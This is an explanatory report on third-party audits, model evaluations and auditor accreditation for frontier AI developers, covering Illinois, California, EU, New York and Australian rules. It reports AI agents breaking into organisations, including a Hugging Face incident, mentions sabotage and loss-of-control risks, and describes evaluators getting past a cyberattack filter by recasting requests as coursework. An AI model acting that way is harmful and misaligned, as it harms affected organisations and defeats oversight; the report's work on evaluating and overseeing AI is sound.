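# Accrediting AI auditors and requiring third-party model evaluations

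## What third-party audits, model evaluations and accreditation are

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, a body that is neither the company nor its customer checks the company's practices or claims against written criteria. In other industries, outside accountants have long examined company accounts, and laboratories have long tested consumer products. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, face less of this scrutiny than company accounts or consumer products do. The paper, by several dozen researchers, proposes a private auditing profession.

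The idea moved quickly from research papers into politics in 2026. AI agents attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability, and the heads of leading AI companies then committed to outside evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Illinois and California passed laws on the subject. At the White House in September, executives of six companies signed a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

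### The parties and what passes between them

In a complete regime, a rule-maker, usually a legislature, an agency or a standards body, writes the audit criteria. The developer gives an auditor access to its records, staff and models. The auditor compares what it finds with the criteria and writes a report, often in a full version for the developer and a shorter one for the public. A regulator reads the report and can require the developer to fix problems, impose a fine or take no action. An accreditation body checks whether the auditor is competent and impartial, and can withdraw the auditor's accreditation.

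The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, assigns most of these roles. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, says the Department of Commerce would set the standards for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), the bill's name for licensed auditors. Each large developer would bring in an outside auditor to certify that the developer complies with its own published safety framework. The bill also includes a civil penalty for developers that break the rules, which the Attorney General could enforce, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the sponsors. Because the developer writes the framework, it also writes many of the criteria on which the auditor judges it.

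Other designs merge some of the roles. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists proposals for a single independent or semi-independent testing body, for a government body that approves AI systems before release, and for embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company.

### Compliance audits and model evaluations

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what it promised or what the law requires. The Illinois law calls for such audits from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can do once someone gets around its safeguards. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but a company can pass one and fail the other.

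Suppose a developer called Tarn publishes a framework with three promises. Tarn will test each new model on twenty computer-intrusion tasks before release, a safety committee will review any model that solves more than ten, and the public version will have a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. An auditor reads the test logs, the committee's minutes and the filter's settings. The auditor finds that the model solved four tasks, so it didn't need committee review, and that the filter is running. Tarn passes the audit because it kept all three promises.

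An outside evaluator now tests the same model. Tarn's staff had given it one attempt at each task and no tools. The evaluator gives it a command line, more time and ten attempts, and it solves thirteen tasks. (Trying to bring out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation.) The evaluator then rewrites a hundred requests for attack code as homework for a security course, and the filter lets forty through. Nobody at Tarn lied, but the framework didn't specify how hard the testers would try or what the filter had to withstand.

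*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong about New York's law on frontier developers, argues that a compliance audit should be only one of four checks. Capability replication, in which outsiders repeat the developer's own measurements, would have found Tarn's thirteen solved tasks. Adversarial testing of the safeguards would have exposed the filter. An assessment of the framework's adequacy would have examined whether promises this loose could manage the risk at all.

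Conversely, Tarn's next model might look harmless in every test while its staff leave the model's files on an unguarded server. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Apollo, whose business is testing models, adds that the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, before release. Its example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says tests of the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to examine the whole organisation. They use the term "abstraction error" for judging a company's total risk after studying only one component.

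A model evaluation also needs a pass mark, because a result alone doesn't determine whether the model passed. Tarn's model fails at thirteen of twenty only because the framework had already set ten as the number that triggers a review. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen (2025) recommends that evaluators set the acceptable range before they run the test.

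People disagree about whether one organisation should do both jobs. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as both verifying a company's claims and evaluating its systems, though they allow auditors to subcontract or form consortia. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, finds it odd to combine them. He separates "fact generation", such as testing for dangerous abilities, from "evidence analysis", such as reviewing a company's own risk report, and thinks the two may require quite different skills. He also expects outsiders to produce only a small share of the facts that matter in a risk assessment, and the company to report the rest. If he is right, much of an auditor's work will be judging evidence that others produced.

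### Degrees of independence and kinds of recognition

A first-party assessment is the developer's own, like Tarn's twenty tasks. A second-party assessment comes from a customer, such as a bank that inspects a supplier's chatbot before signing the contract. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is neither the developer nor a customer. Government testers can be second or third parties, since a ministry that tests a model it plans to buy is a customer.

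The labels identify the assessor but don't show how independent it is. Bogen therefore grades independence by whether the developer decides which systems the assessor sees, what it may ask and whether its findings are made public. An outside contractor that Tarn pays, briefs and can silence is nominally a third party but has little independence on Bogen's scale. A company's own staff are less independent but have privileged access to its systems, and Bogen credits them with thorough assessments that leave documents for later scrutiny.

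Four words describe the official standing of auditors and the companies they check, and bills and news reports do not always keep them apart.

| Term | Who or what receives it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | An auditor | The auditor's name is on an official list. Entry need not involve any test of competence. |
| Certification | A product, process or organisation | An outside body states that it meets a standard. |
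| Accreditation | An auditor | A body above the auditors recognises this one as competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. |
| Licensing | An auditor | The state permits the auditor to work, and can refuse or withdraw permission. |

So an auditor might certify Tarn, and an accreditation body might accredit the auditor. California's new registry of evaluators is an example of registration, and the FRONTIER Act's scheme for verifiers is an example of licensing. A New York State Assembly bill uses the word "accreditation" for a status that a state office would grant to verifiers and could revoke. If the law accepts audits only from accredited firms, accreditation is much the same as a licence.

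Registration is the weakest of these, and a reader could easily mistake a place on a government list for a mark of quality. The problem is clearer in the White House document, which relies on outside auditors whom no public body has to approve. Desai (2026), an opinion piece on that document in *Schellman CEO*, is headed "Who audits the AI auditors?" Avani Desai has a commercial interest in the answer because she runs an assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, but it is still the right question to ask.

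### Why outsiders should check

The case for outside assessment begins with the fact that a developer knows more about its own tests than anyone else does. Tarn's staff know how many attempts they allowed and which tests they dropped, while its customers see only a published score. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely includes the exact test conditions or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

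The company also has reasons to report favourably, since a bad result can delay a release while competitors go ahead. Brundage and colleagues say that relying on companies "grading their own homework" has a poor record in many industries. An outside evaluator only partly solves this problem if the company does the hiring. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose.

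Some of the evidence has to stay private. A full account of how the evaluator got past Tarn's filter would show attackers how to do it, and details of training are trade secrets. An auditor can read such material under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a conclusion. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering" when the conclusion depends on facts that the report leaves out, though he doesn't mean the term as a criticism and says he will probably look for another. Readers then cannot check the reasoning and have to trust the auditor, so accreditation matters much more than it would if the auditor worked from public evidence.

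Developers accept part of this case. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), says that in appropriate contexts, outside assessments can help confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a company's expertise. Governments could also do the checking themselves, but Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors because they doubt that the state alone would have the necessary expertise, capacity and speed.

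### The danger of false confidence

The main objection is that a weak audit is worse than none. A press release could truthfully say that Tarn had passed an independent audit, and a hospital or bank might wrongly take that to mean the model was safe. Without the audit, that customer would at least have known that no outsider had checked.

This worry predates the current laws. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked for comments on AI accountability, some respondents warned of rote checklists, capture by industry and "audit-washing". The legal scholars Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined that last term for using weak audit criteria to misrepresent an AI system. Respondents also disagreed about whether anyone could audit AI before there were agreed criteria. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) nevertheless recommended mandatory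 audits for designated high-risk systems. The agency said auditors should at least be able to validate a company's claims about performance, limitations and internal controls.

A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Employers must publish the results, but the law doesn't require them to stop using a biased tool. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, could identify only about 20 employers that had completed and published an audit. This is good evidence that requiring audits can achieve very little. It is weaker evidence that audits create false confidence, because so few published audits are unlikely to have reassured many people. That risk would be greater under an audit regime for frontier AI that covered a handful of famous companies and whose verdicts were widely reported.

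The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from results about a model outside the test's particular settings. Even a competent and honest auditor can therefore be confident in a conclusion that the test does not support.

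Brundage and colleagues respond by grading audits on four assurance levels, based on how deep the auditor went and how far it had to take the company's word. A higher level means the audit supports more confidence. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and only at level 4 can auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues, who advocate auditing, judged that neither level 3 nor level 4 was feasible as of January 2026.

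### Conditions for effective assessment

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit that works on civil rights in technology, takes a position between the advocates and the objectors. In September 2026 it set out eight factors it considers necessary for effective third-party assessment. It warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most serious sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as an example of a law too narrow in scope to change what employers do.

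The same work warns of capture and of "regulatory moats", rules that shield established companies from newcomers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). It also says that industry proposals mostly address catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. Bogen, a co-author, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". In Tarn's case, the evaluator's figures of thirteen and forty have no effect if no one has the power to delay the release or order a better filter.

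Her 2025 report had already called for assessors to disclose their methods, assumptions and the version of the system they examined. It also said that assessors need adequate money, time and staff, and that people without technical training should take part, because some harms only become visible where people use a system.

Evaluators have their own, narrower list, which covers embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluator, do no other significant business with it and never tie its pay to its findings. It also asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise, and asks evaluators to be open about their methods and access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) disputes that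 the Forum's members meet a strict standard of independence, objecting that they have substantial ties to the AI industry through donors and through staff who move between the two, and that the Forum's separate independence rules overlook things like a pending job offer.

### Who does the work now

A few small organisations, mostly nonprofits, do much of the outside testing of frontier models. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Their work already includes both kinds that Shlegeris distinguishes. METR tests models for dangerous capabilities and has also reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that the company's models might commit sabotage.

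Commercial firms come from related fields. Schellman, Desai's company, is a cybersecurity assessor that has added AI to its services. Developers can also hire specialists to try to break into their computer systems.

Governments also run their own institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute tests for dangerous capabilities, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has evaluated a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In May 2026 the Trump administration announced that it intended to test frontier models before release, which the American centre would do. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) welcomed government oversight as overdue but objected that a single checkpoint in a laboratory cannot replace scrutiny at every stage from development to use.

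The private evaluators work under contract with the companies whose models they test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that this can create a conflict of interest. Under the White House document, companies can choose whether to sign such contracts.

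## Deciding who must be audited and how binding the duty is

### A pledge, an incentive or a legal duty

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the least binding way to bring in outside auditors. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, 2026, *‘Robust Internal Control’*), but a signatory would not break any law by dismissing its auditor.

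Companies can adopt a pledge quickly. Six accepted this one on a single day, while the audit duty that Illinois passed the same year doesn't start until 2028. A pledge may also have some indirect legal weight, because a company that advertises an outside audit and never has one could face a claim that it deceived the public. California's Attorney General is already suing OpenAI, alleging that it "misled and endangered the public" about its safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). But the company with the most to hide also has the most reason to leave a voluntary scheme, or to stay in it and choose an undemanding auditor.

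A government can instead leave the audit optional and reward developers that have one. An early version of California's SB 813, for example, would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims. The size of the reward is hard to get right, because a small one will attract few developers and a large one will lead them to look for whichever auditor certifies most easily. A defence against lawsuits also weakens the claims of people the model has injured, who had no say in the choice of auditor.

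A legal duty puts the same cost on every covered company, so none gains an advantage by skipping the audit. It also requires lawmakers to decide exactly which companies it covers.

### Computing power, revenue or use

Laws on frontier AI usually set their scope by the computing power used to train a model, because the developer knows that number before anyone has tested the model. In Illinois the threshold is 10^26 operations, including any the developer later uses for fine-tuning. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, if training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also apply that label to a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

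The computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Training methods improve, so matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train two years ago may take far fewer now. A developer can also give a small model much of a large model's ability by training it on the large model's answers. A fixed computing threshold therefore exempts more capable models from audits each year unless someone lowers it.

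Illinois adds a revenue test to spare small companies. Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer from the previous section, has trained a model with three times the threshold amount of computing power but earned only $400 million last year. It must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need an auditor. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors but had nothing on sale yet wouldn't need one either, even if its model were the most dangerous in the country. California's expert advisers have proposed that the rules also cover any company that spends heavily on AI research, whatever its revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of frontier AI, endorsed that change in *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions published by the Governor of California.

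Lawmakers can also regulate a particular use of AI, whatever the size of the model or the company. This makes sense where the harm depends on the setting, because a small program that ranks job applicants can discriminate as much as a huge one. But regulating a use is difficult when it takes place inside thousands of organisations, where outsiders often can't see it.

### Local Law 144

Local Law 144, the New York City hiring law mentioned earlier, shows how badly this can go. The law, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The city's rules narrowed that phrase to cover only tools whose output is the sole factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a conclusion that a person reached by other means.

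A covered employer must have an independent auditor test the tool within the year before using it. The auditor compares how often the tool selects, or scores highly, people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must post the results on its website and give candidates ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation.

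In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the results on the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Under 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit, but this isn't a compliance rate, because an employer without a posted audit might not be breaking the law. It might use no such tool, or it might have decided, perhaps correctly, that its recruiters give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

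The city did little to check whether companies were complying. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (Office of the New York State Comptroller, 2025) found that the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. The low number is unsurprising, since applicants rejected by a program rarely learn that one was involved. The department checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's general helpline to complain about hiring tools, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

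The two reviews together are much better evidence than the count of posted audits alone. The Comptroller's comparison suggests that an official who looked for violations could find them, so the vague scope is not the only problem. Frontier AI should be easier to supervise because it involves a handful of large, well-known companies, but that helps only if the law makes them declare themselves and somebody checks the declaration.

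### Before release, every year or after an incident

An audit before release can stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. It also delays the release, so the developer will press for a quick answer. And it comes too late to prevent incidents that happen before release, like the Hugging Face one.

A yearly audit is easier to schedule and better suited to checking a company's habits, such as whether its safety committee actually meets. But if a company releases a model in February and its auditor arrives the following January, the public will have used the model for eleven months, and the company may have replaced it twice. An audit after an incident focuses on a specific failure, but it depends on the company noticing and reporting the incident.

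A yearly audit of procedures can be combined with a model evaluation before each release and an investigation after an accident. Illinois requires only the yearly audit.

### The Illinois audit duty

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers. The audit duty applies to any developer that has a model above the computing threshold and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

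The law firm Cooley gives 2028 as the date the Act takes effect, but from 1 January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The list avoids much of New York City's trouble, because anyone will be able to look for an audit from each company on it. But a developer that denies meeting the computing threshold would still be missing from the list.

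The audit covers only the section of the Act that requires a large developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, issue a report with each new model, send the Agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are elsewhere in the Act, so the audit doesn't cover them. Cooley says the audit covers compliance with the whole Act, which is broader than the text requires.

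The Act also does not require anyone outside the company to test a model. A developer's framework must describe its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", and the report on each new model must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could apparently comply by describing a very limited approach and following it.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". It must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who know about the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's result.

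The Act creates no body to accredit auditors and no official list of them, so the developer initially decides whether a firm is competent. If it chose badly, the Attorney General could perhaps argue in court that no valid audit had taken place, but only after the fact. California is preparing to recognise auditors. SB 813 provides for the state to designate qualified auditors as IVOs, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and AB 1405 creates the registry. Unlike the Act, neither California measure obliges a developer to hire an auditor.

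**Access.** The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published. But the company may restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and impose confidentiality. The Act gives the auditor no express right to question staff or run the model.

**The report.** The auditor has to describe:

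- whether the developer has substantially complied, and any material departures with the reasons for them
- how the company could improve its procedures for complying
- the company's internal controls, in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority
- who worked on the audit, what conflicts of interest they had and how the auditor handled them
- the method and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed

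The lead auditor signs to certify the results. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions". It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

State officials don't receive the full version. The developer sends the redacted copy to the Agency and the Attorney General, and if they ask for the report, the Act again gives them access "with redactions". Cooley's summary doesn't make this clear, since it says the developer publishes a redacted version and provides "the audit report" to the two offices. The developer may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must explain the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow.

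Suppose Tarn's auditor found that staff had left a model's files on an unguarded server. Tarn could black out the passage on the grounds that it would help hackers. That would be a fair reason to keep it off the website but a poor one to keep it from the emergency agency, and the Act doesn't distinguish between the two audiences.

One clause exempts from freedom-of-information requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of the Agency or the Attorney General". The drafters apparently expected officials to hold some unredacted reports, but the provisions on the audit itself give officials no right to one. The Attorney General could presumably seek the full text during a lawsuit, though he would first have to suspect a violation from reading the redacted copy. SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, also required a yearly audit,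 but it would have given the Attorney General the unredacted report on request.

### What a violation costs

In Illinois, a developer that skips its audit, breaks its own framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

The maximum penalty of $3 million is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for a company that has just crossed the $500 million line. Lawmakers had much larger companies in mind. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source quoted in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026). At that rate, the maximum penalty is less than 0.005 percent of annual revenue.

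The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.95 billion, 650 times the Illinois maximum. Regulators seldom impose the highest fine available. The Illinois limit applies to each violation, so fines for several violations could add up.

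A developer that didn't want to be audited could treat the Illinois penalty as a modest annual charge. Bad publicity and unhappy business customers would probably worry it more. But Cooley warns that an audit report may become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. A company that expected a damaging report might therefore think $1 million a reasonable price for not having one, at least in the first year.

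### Outside evaluation under EU law

The EU combines a legal duty with a voluntary code. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. The Act allows the provider to do this testing itself.

The expectation of outside evaluation comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to doing its own testing, as part of the assessment before the model goes on the market.

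The code allows two exceptions. A developer needn't bring in outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It is also excused if it looks early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for twenty business days, and can't find one, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. The second exception could matter in practice because there are few qualified evaluators and several developers want them at the same time. How often companies use it will depend largely on what counts as qualified, and the code leaves the first judgement of that to the developer.

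Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined in 2025. Meta must still meet the duties in the AI Act and show by other means that it does. Signatories can demonstrate compliance more easily, and the Commission takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine. These benefits give companies an incentive to sign, but only because the law imposes the duties. A company that did not have to demonstrate compliance would gain little by signing.

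The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself instead of relying on evaluators the developer chose. It can do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel, or when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance. It can appoint independent experts for the work and demand access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses access risks the 3 percent fine. If the evaluation gives serious grounds for concern, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk, and it can restrict or recall the model.

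These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them. On paper they are much stronger than any in Illinois, where officials can't order a test and may not see everything the auditor wrote. But the AI Office can hardly evaluate every model in depth, so its powers work best as a threat that makes companies take seriously the outside evaluations they arrange themselves.

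### The California panel's recommendations

California law already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but it doesn't require an audit. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) commissioned a plan to strengthen the law after AI agents had defeated security measures at several organisations. The resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the emergency services office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

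Under the plan, the state would set minimum standards for safety and security, and companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, a far more demanding timetable than a yearly audit. The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise, according to CalMatters. These auditors would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess companies continually and give regulators their findings unredacted, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Giving regulators unredacted findings returns to the approach of SB 1047.

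It also changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to prove that they comply, and if a company couldn't, a court could forbid it to develop models further until it did. Suppose Tarn's auditor couldn't tell whether the logs were complete. In Illinois the auditor would record the doubt, and the Attorney General would have to establish a violation. Under the California plan, that doubt could be enough for a court to stop Tarn from training its next model. This would give developers a strong reason to keep good records. It would also give auditors considerable power over companies, so an auditor's errors would do more harm.

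Other recommendations go beyond audits:

- The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and companies would have to report any loss of control even if nobody was hurt.
- Companies would need a tested plan for shutting down their models, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could limit how much computing power a company uses to have AI systems do AI research. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which models design their own successors.

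Accounts of the plan differ on whom it would cover. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) promises baseline standards for "all AI companies", while Wiblin and UA.News describe duties on large frontier developers. The difference matters to a small company that builds a product on someone else's model. The narrower reading better fits the plan's focus on catastrophic risk and its proposed change to the definition of a large developer, but the legislature would have to settle this in a bill.

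The plan explicitly leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors, as Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI noted in the governor's collection of reactions. CalMatters reports that one option is for the state to assign them. The plan also doesn't address discrimination, job losses or harm to children. Its coauthors argue that having credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk would make it easier to evaluate models for other harms later. That is plausible for licensing and access rules, but less so for expertise, since testing how well a model can break into computers teaches an auditor little about bias in hiring.

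Almost all the published reactions are favourable, but the governor's office selected most of them, so they are weak evidence of a bill's prospects. The industry's reaction was milder. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer told CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of independent evaluation, but did not express support for the report's terms.

None of this is law. Legislators returned to Sacramento on 7 December 2026 and could introduce new bills from that day. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority once he takes office in January. Wiblin, who supports the plan and wants it to go further, notes that Becerra's list omits the limit on AI research by AI.

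Wiblin also explains why speed is difficult. By default, a law that California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, the same month audits begin in Illinois. An urgency measure takes effect when signed but needs two-thirds of both houses, and winning those extra votes could mean weakening the rules. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority but takes effect about three months after the session ends. He also expects companies to challenge the law in court, most likely over free speech, California's reach beyond its borders and the lack of due process in an emergency shutdown.

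### National duties under discussion

Australia also announced on 10 November that it would legislate to make frontier AI companies allow independent evaluation of their models, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the announcement included no start date and no threshold for which companies are covered.

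An Australian parliamentary committee has since recommended evaluation and auditing, with evaluators embedded at the developers. Most frontier developers train their models abroad, and the committee suggested that these developers could meet the requirements through the international network of government AI safety institutes, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). This may be the only practical option for a country that hosts few developers, but Australia would then depend on tests that other governments ran to their own standards.

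In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in current regulation. These include the lack of independent verification of safety claims, of safety evidence before release, and of any legal power to obtain access to models.

A binding federal duty in the United States looks harder to achieve. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes it needs to reach a final vote, but the president can veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. The November elections gave the Democrats 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if they all voted to override a veto of a measure such as the FRONTIER Act, the override would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

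Illinois has already planned for a federal duty. A developer could follow federal rules instead of the state's if the Agency found them substantially equivalent or stricter and if they required independent audits. The White House Accord would be unlikely to qualify because it has no binding requirements.

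## Setting the standards that auditors check against

An audit cannot be stricter than its criteria. When a developer writes many of those criteria itself, as in Illinois, even a careful auditor with full access may have to pass a company that promised very little, as long as it kept those promises.

### One promise under three kinds of criteria

Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer, promises to test every new model for biological misuse before release, to find out whether the model could help someone turn a pathogen or toxin into a weapon.

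If the criteria are Tarn's own framework, the auditor compares the date of the test with the date of release, reads the results and checks that the right people reviewed them. The test might be only fifty multiple-choice questions, and the auditor might think that inadequate, but Tarn has still followed its framework if the framework doesn't say how to test. A company's own framework does have the advantage of fitting its models, and the company can update it quickly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company against regulations and the industry's best practices as well as its own policies, and to be able to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the ones the company picked.

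A management standard describes how an organisation should run itself. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. According to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023; revised 2026), it requires a business to adopt an AI policy, set objectives, assess the effects of its systems, employ competent people and keep records. An auditor applying it would ask whether Tarn had considered biological misuse, whether its testers were qualified and whether they documented their work. Under the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an auditor would similarly ask whether Tarn had identified the risk, chosen a way to measure it and acted on the result.

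Neither document specifies how much help with a weapon is too much. Hadfield and Clark object that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves all the technical detail to the business. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) adds that both documents are intended mainly for organisations governing their own AI. A management standard can still reveal that a company has nobody in charge of testing. But it assumes that good procedures lead to safer systems. Kim and colleagues share that assumption, but acknowledge that confirming it would take long studies across many fields. Their own method therefore examines both the procedures and the results. They have tried it on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing, neither of which resembles a frontier model.

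The third option is to require an outcome. Hadfield and Clark suggest a rule requiring high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks on a model would not help non-state groups produce certain toxins. An auditor would have to attack the model or examine how others had attacked it. If the attacks succeeded, Tarn would fail the audit even though it had run its fifty questions on time.

A standard can also set the required outcome as a number. A Chinese standard for generative AI services requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything. Any competent auditor could check this, but a clear number may give a false impression of safety. If a model refuses 95 percent of dangerous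 requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries twenty different wordings has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. For biological weapons, a limit would have to account for persistent attackers and how useful the answers were.

### Rules for the company and rules for the auditor

Financial reporting has separate rules for the company and for its auditor. Accounting rules set when the company counts a sale as revenue. Auditing rules cover how the auditor checks, for instance how to choose a sample of invoices and when to contact customers directly. Frontier AI needs both kinds of rules. The Illinois requirement to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" concerns the auditor's work and doesn't specify how Tarn should test a model.

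Auditors already have general rules in ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking things other than past financial accounts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists five techniques that auditors use under the standard. At Tarn, an auditor could inspect the test logs, watch staff run a test, interview them, ask an outside laboratory to confirm its part in the work, and rerun a test. An auditor could do all five well and still not know what result should stop a release.

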